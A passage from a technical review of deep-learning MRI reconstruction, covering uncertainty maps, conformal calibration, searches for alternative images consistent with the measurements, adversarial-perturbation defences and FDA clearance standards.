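Broad training on real scans needs raw k-space data, which hospitals rarely keep. Lin and Heckel's 413,000 slices already include most of the large public collections. Simulation avoids that limit but covers only the masks and physical effects that developers think to include. Adaptation needs much less data. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues trained on 300 to 400 slices per experiment, and neither they nor Liu and colleagues needed earlier scans from the new source.

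The methods need computing time at different stages. Shang and colleagues trained SIM on servers with eight graphics processors, but each new image then takes a single pass through the network. Test-time training repeats part of the training for every slice, which delays the patient's images. Liu and colleagues give no running times for BiasRecon, but it must be slower than a single pass because it runs 100 denoising steps and adjusts its settings along the way.

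A network with fixed weights cannot fit the noise in a new scan, but it may smooth too much or too little if the noise level is outside its training range. Test-time training carries the greatest risk of fitting noise. A VarNet has about 30 million weights, while a slice from 15 coils at 4x acceleration provides a few hundred thousand measurements, so only the reserved data prevent the network from reproducing the noise. BiasRecon adjusts fewer than 100 numbers, so it can hardly fit a noise pattern, but it also has less freedom to correct large errors.

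Fixed weights also have a practical advantage. A hospital can test such a network on its own scans and expect the same network to run the next day. Test-time training produces slightly different weights for every scan, so the hospital would have to test the training procedure instead.

Neither approach recovers information that the scanner did not record. In the four-pixel example, the network that had learned to make the first pixel brighter than the third returned a wrong image that fitted the data exactly. The self-supervised loss for such an image is zero, so test-time training does not correct the error. Wider training could include images in which the third pixel is brighter by the same amount. If nothing in the data distinguishes the two kinds of image and both are equally common, a network trained to minimise squared error would return their average, (4, 1, 4, 1), which would be wrong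 for every image in the training set.

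## Checking a reconstruction when no full scan exists

In everyday use there is no fully sampled reference, so software cannot compute PSNR or SSIM. In *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) believe hospitals do not scan faster mainly because there is no automatic check of the reconstruction.

The software can always simulate the measurements of its own output x̂ and compare them with the data:

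‖y − A x̂‖ / ‖y‖

A large mismatch means the image has an error, but a small one does little to show that the image is correct, because changes in the null space do not affect the measured data. In the four-pixel example, even the image (104, 1, -96, 1) has a mismatch of zero. Iagaru and colleagues mention an earlier method that separates out the part of an error in the null space, but it needs the true image. Their own bounds on false details estimate how far apart the possible images are, but do not identify the correct one. A better check has to use something besides the measured data, such as the network's errors on earlier patients.

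### Predicting the error at each pixel

Giannakopoulos and colleagues trained a VarNet on fastMRI scans, froze its weights, and then trained two U-Nets to predict the possible error in its images. The U-Nets take only the finished reconstruction as input. For each pixel, one predicts how far the true brightness might lie below the reconstructed value, and the other predicts how far it might lie above. The uncertainty map shows the distance between these two limits at each pixel.

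The training method is quantile regression. Suppose the upper limit u should exceed the true brightness v in 95% of cases. The loss is then

0.95 (v − u) if v > u, and 0.05 (u − v) otherwise

The loss for the upper limit u penalizes a limit that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Raising u slightly therefore increases the loss a little wherever u is already above the true value and reduces it much more wherever u is below. The two effects balance when the true value exceeds u in 5% of cases. The lower limit uses the same loss with the two weights exchanged. The U-Nets require full scans only during training.

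The paper sets its target level at α = 90%. Under its own formulas, the intervals would then need to contain only 10% of the true pixel values, but the reported widths suggest that 90% is meant. VarNet's PSNR of about 40 dB on fastMRI knees at 4x corresponds to a typical error of 1% of the maximum brightness. If the errors are normally distributed, an interval containing 90% of them is 3.3% wide, and one containing 10% is 0.25% wide. The average reported width for knees at 4x was 4.6%, which is closer to the first figure.

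Giannakopoulos and colleagues tested the maps by calculating the correlation between predicted uncertainty and true error across the pixels of each test scan. They compared quantile regression with a simpler method, in which one U-Net predicts the size of the error directly.

| Scans | Quantile regression | Direct prediction of error size |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, 2x | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Brain, 4x | 0.91 | 0.69 |
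| Brain, 6x | 0.92 | Not tested |
| Brain, 10x | 0.90 | Not tested |
| Knee, 4x | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Knee, 6x | 0.82 | Not tested |

They blurred both maps before calculating these values. Without the blur, the correlation for brains fell to 0.39, partly because of random noise in the reference image, which no map could predict. But the blur spreads each pixel over a spot about five pixels wide, so although the high correlations show that the maps indicate the less reliable areas of an image, they don't show that the maps can mark a lesion only a few pixels across.

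In the example images, uncertainty was higher at several brain lesions and low at a meniscal tear that VarNet had reconstructed well. Giannakopoulos and colleagues do not report how often the uncertainty maps flag a lost lesion.

They suggest using the maps to decide how fast to scan. In an earlier reader study they cite, 100% of VarNet's T2 brain images at 4x were fit for general diagnosis, compared with 97% at 6x, 62% at 8x and 17% at 10x. They therefore took the highest uncertainty at 4x as the limit for faster scans. One healthy brain stayed below this limit at 10x. Of three abnormal brains, one stayed below it at 6x and two did not, so a scanner could measure more lines for those two patients.

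### What the coverage guarantee assumes

A network trained to predict intervals often makes them too narrow or too wide on new scans. Conformal calibration corrects this with scans that were not used for training. Giannakopoulos and colleagues multiply the distances to both limits by the smallest factor that keeps the share of true pixel values outside the intervals, plus a safety margin, within the permitted 10%. For brains, this widened the intervals by 31% at 2x acceleration to 87% at 10x.

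With a probability of at least 90%, the resulting intervals contain at least 90% of the true pixel values on new scans. This guarantee holds regardless of how good the U-Nets are, but it requires the calibration scans and the new scans to be independent samples from the same source.

Even then, the guarantee concerns an average over all pixels. A slice of 320 by 320 pixels can have 10,240 values outside their intervals and still meet the target, so every pixel of a 10-pixel lesion could be outside its interval in every patient who has one.

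The design of the U-Nets makes this more likely when a bright lesion has vanished. Each distance is a fraction between 0 and 1 multiplied by the reconstructed brightness and by λ, which is 1.54 for brains at 4x. If VarNet reconstructs a pixel at 0.1, the upper limit is at most 0.1 + 1.54 × 0.1, or about 0.25. A lesion with a true brightness of 0.5 would be above that limit, however much uncertainty the U-Nets predict.

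The number of calibration scans matters too. The safety margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent samples is likely to be from the true average. At 90% confidence, the margin is √(ln 10 / (2n)), which is about 4 percentage points for the 689 brain volumes used for calibration and 15 points for the 50 knee volumes. The 15-point margin is larger than the 10% allowance, so this method cannot provide the guarantee with only 50 volumes. Counting every slice as a separate sample would shrink the margin, but slices of the same knee are not independent.

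Giannakopoulos and colleagues checked how much λ depends on the size of the calibration set. For brain scans at 6x acceleration, λ was 1.59 with the full set, 1.63 with half of it and 1.58 with a quarter. More scans from fastMRI would therefore hardly change λ, but scans from another hospital might. Intervals that extend 1.645 standard deviations of the error in each direction cover 90% of normally distributed errors. If the errors double on a new scanner and the intervals stay the same, coverage falls to 59%. The U-Nets might widen the intervals for a noisier image, but not necessarily by enough. A hospital could recalibrate λ for its own scanner, but it would need fully sampled scans of its own patients.

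The same kind of calibration can be applied to a clinical measurement instead of individual pixels. *CUTE-MRI* (Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this to adapt the scan time to each patient. A guarantee about a measurement doctors use is more directly relevant than one about an average pixel, but conformal calibration still requires representative scans.

### Unfamiliar lesions, masks and attacks

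Giannakopoulos and colleagues tested two changes that were absent from the training data, both on brain scans at 6x acceleration. When they inserted a handmade bright lesion, uncertainty increased markedly around it. When they changed the central block of k-space from 5.3% of the lines to 16% or 3%, with the acceleration unchanged, both the error and the uncertainty rose. Uncertainty should rise in both cases, but the evidence consists of example images. They did not report whether the intervals still contained 90% of the true values, and neither test involved a new scanner.

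An inserted lesion is also an easy case if it remains visible in the reconstruction. If VarNet had erased it, the U-Nets would have received an image without a lesion. In the experiment by Iagaru and colleagues, a network returned nearly the same image with and without a pineal cyst. Uncertainty maps computed from those two images would also be nearly the same. Both might show high uncertainty in that area, but they could not show which patient had the cyst. Giannakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are unreliable when the reconstruction is confidently wrong.

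*Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions* (Macdonald, März and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to detect such failures using interval arithmetic. The method replaces the weights in a network's last layers with ranges of values, so the software can calculate a lowest and a highest output for every pixel. Training penalises intervals that are wide or that miss the true brightness.

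Macdonald and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs and on CT scans with a 30-degree gap in the viewing angles, but not on MRI. For CT scans under attack, the correlation between the change in interval width and the change in the image was 0.56. It was 0.28 for a common alternative, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output varies. When they inserted the silhouette of a dove into the scans, the correlation with its location was 0.52 for the interval method and 0.26 for the alternative.

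These tests were easier than clinical use because they compared the intervals for a clean scan with those for an altered version of it, and a hospital has only one version. The attack was also designed only to damage the image, not to keep the intervals narrow.

### Searching for other images that fit the data

The software can show the radiologist several images that all fit the measurements, instead of attaching a warning to one image. Diffusion models can produce these when run repeatedly, but most runs return the more likely images. If a lesion appears in 5% of runs, there is an 86% chance that three runs will all miss it. Iagaru and colleagues add that the variation between runs may be a poor measure of uncertainty if the model produces images unlike real ones. For example, a false detail would look certain if it appeared in every run.

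Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Detail*, search for different images deliberately. Their method starts from a reconstruction made by any other method and creates two slightly altered copies. It then concentrates on boxes in which a detection network suspects an abnormality, or which a radiologist has drawn by hand. The detection network, trained on the knee abnormalities marked in fastMRI+, describes the contents of each box with a list of numbers called features. The software repeats three steps:

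1. It changes each copy in the direction that makes its features differ most from those of the other images.
2. If a copy is now too far from the original reconstruction, the software moves it back to the permitted distance.
3. It replaces the copy's k-space values at the measured locations with the scanner's data.

The last step removes any change that is inconsistent with the measurements, so the copies can differ only in what the scanner did not record. The search takes about three seconds per image, while a single run of a diffusion model may take several minutes.

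The first step resembles an adversarial attack on the detection network, and could change the features greatly without producing anything a person would recognise. Morshuis and colleagues therefore used adversarial training to make the network resistant to small perturbations. With an ordinary detection network, their method did no better than repeated sampling.

Morshuis and colleagues applied the search to images from VarNet and two diffusion models. A second detection network looked for the ten most common types of knee abnormality in each set of three images. It found a larger share of the annotated abnormalities than it did in a single reconstruction or in three images from the original method, which for VarNet came from three separately trained networks. The mean average precision, a score that also penalises false alarms, stayed about the same or improved. They show the gains in a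 chart but do not state their size.

In two of the examples, the original reconstruction was too smooth to show an abnormality. The altered copies showed a loss of cartilage thickness in one knee and a severe ligament sprain in the other, both present in the full scans.

No radiologist judged the images, so it is unclear how much the method would improve diagnosis. The test of hand-drawn boxes also favoured the method, because Morshuis and colleagues simulated them by shifting and resizing the boxes around known abnormalities, which limited the search to roughly the right area.

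A sprain that appears in one of the copies is possible but unconfirmed, since the image without it fits the measurements equally well. Morshuis and colleagues suggest that a clinician could respond to such a disagreement by acquiring more data, which might settle the question. Agreement between the three images is weaker evidence, because the search covers only the selected boxes and a limited distance from the original image, so it may miss another possible image.

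On a new scanner, the third step should still work if the forward model is accurate, because it depends on physics. But the choice of boxes and the features depend on what the detection network learned from fastMRI+ knees. The network might miss abnormalities in noisier images, and it would need new annotations for other body parts. Morshuis and colleagues tested the method only on fastMRI knees.

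### Reconstructing a simulated second scan

Running the network a second time can also help check a reconstruction. In *Training-Free Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based MRI Reconstruction*, Saberi, Zhang and Akcakaya (2025) use the network's output to simulate a second scan that measures different k-space lines. They then run the network on the simulated data and check whether the resulting image agrees with the original measurements.

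Their networks keep the output close to the measured lines, so a successful attack mainly corrupts the lines that the scanner skipped. The second, simulated scan includes some of those corrupted lines. When the network predicts the originally measured lines from them, its prediction should disagree with the real data. Without an attack, a good network should predict them well.

An early version of the paper, which had detection in its title, turned this into a test. With x̂₁ for the first image and x̂₂ for the second, it calculates

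(‖y − A x̂₂‖ − ‖y − A x̂₁‖) / ‖y‖

and reports an attack if the result exceeds a threshold. On two types of fastMRI knee scan and one type of brain scan at 4x, the values for two kinds of attack were clearly separate from those for clean scans. Saberi and colleagues give no rates of missed attacks or false alarms. Detection no longer appears in the title or abstract of the later version, which concentrates on repairing the image.

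The threshold depends on the dataset, which would be a problem on a new scanner. If the network is less accurate there, it would predict the measured lines less well even without an attack, and the test might raise an alarm on every scan. Those alarms could usefully indicate that the network does not suit the scanner, but the test would not distinguish an unfamiliar scan from a perturbed one.

Saberi and colleagues argue that their repair can be fooled only if the two reconstructions are consistent, which would mean that the skipped lines are right. The four-pixel example shows that the reconstructions can be consistent even when the skipped lines are wrong. Suppose the patient's true image is (4, 1, 4, 1), but the network has learned to make the first pixel brighter and returns (5, 1, 3, 1). The simulated second scan is a scan of (5, 1, 3, 1). If the network reconstructs that image correctly,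 the second reconstruction's measurements are again 10 and 6, which match the data. The test can therefore miss a false detail that the network reproduces every time, although it can reveal unstable errors.

### Repairing the image

To repair an image, the software searches for a small correction to the network's input that makes the two reconstructions agree. The search uses gradient steps and a size limit, as an attack does, but it reduces the mismatch rather than increasing the damage. The network's weights do not change. Saberi and colleagues also found a way to estimate the size of the correction when the size of the perturbation is unknown.

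In the early version's results, repair gave the MoDL network a PSNR of 34.03 dB on attacked fat-suppressed knee scans and 35.38 dB on brain scans, compared with 32.87 and 34.03 dB for adversarial training. On ordinary knee scans, adversarial training was slightly better, at 33.99 dB compared with 33.23 dB for repair. Combining the two did best on all three types of scan.

A defence may look strong only because the attack was not designed to overcome it. Saberi and colleagues therefore treated a fixed number of repair rounds as part of the network and searched for perturbations that damage the image both before and after repair. They also gave the attack the exact random noise that the repair would use. The table shows the average PSNR on 75 knee slices.

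| Attack | Before repair | After the fixed number of rounds | After complete repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted to the repair | 16.16 | Not applicable | 34.69 |
| Adapted to 10 rounds | 19.23 | 29.47 | 34.34 |
| Adapted to 25 rounds | 19.32 | 32.79 | 34.16 |
| Adapted to 50 rounds | 19.96 | 33.39 | 34.14 |
| Adapted to 100 rounds | 21.02 | 33.78 | 34.01 |

Even the most effective adapted attack lowered the final PSNR by only 0.68 dB. This is stronger evidence than the tests of randomized smoothing provided, because the search for attacks took the whole defence into account. But the attacks aimed to change the whole image, and a small lesion has little effect on average PSNR. An attack on a lesion alone might remain after the repair and barely change these numbers. The repair is also slow. Against the adapted attacks it took 100 to 119 rounds on average, and each round required several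 reconstructions.

The 2026 conference version, *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, also applies the repair to impulse noise, brief spikes in the raw data that can cause stripes across the image (herringbone artefacts). This makes the method more relevant to hospitals, because such spikes can occur without an attacker.

Buğday and colleagues are sceptical of detectors supported only by experiments, because many earlier detectors of adversarial perturbations have failed. They call for methods that provably work against the worst-case perturbation, and hope that compressed sensing theory can provide such proofs for the narrower problem of detecting perturbations in MRI. Even a perfect detector would miss the errors that a network makes on unperturbed data.

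### What regulators ask makers to show

The FDA cleared Sonic DL as substantially equivalent to an older product. For this type of clearance, the maker must show that the new product has the same intended use as the older one and is as safe and effective. This standard does not require a test with worst-case perturbations. It also sets no minimum number of scanner models or body parts to test, and no maximum rate of lost lesions. However, the FDA can request particular evidence when it reviews a product.

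Because the standard compares a new product with an older one, it may not reveal a weakness that both share. If the older product also uses a neural network, both might fail to show the same kind of faint lesion and the new one could still meet the standard.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues attribute recent clearances of network reconstruction to clinical studies that found images from fourfold accelerated scans interchangeable with those from full scans. Such studies test reconstruction on ordinary patients, which is more relevant to most hospitals than testing it against attacks, but they have the same limits as other reader studies.

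In Sonic DL's clearance summary, GE warns about small, low-contrast lesions and recommends acceleration levels. This information helps hospitals choose their settings, but radiologists can't tell from it whether a lesion is missing from a particular patient's image.
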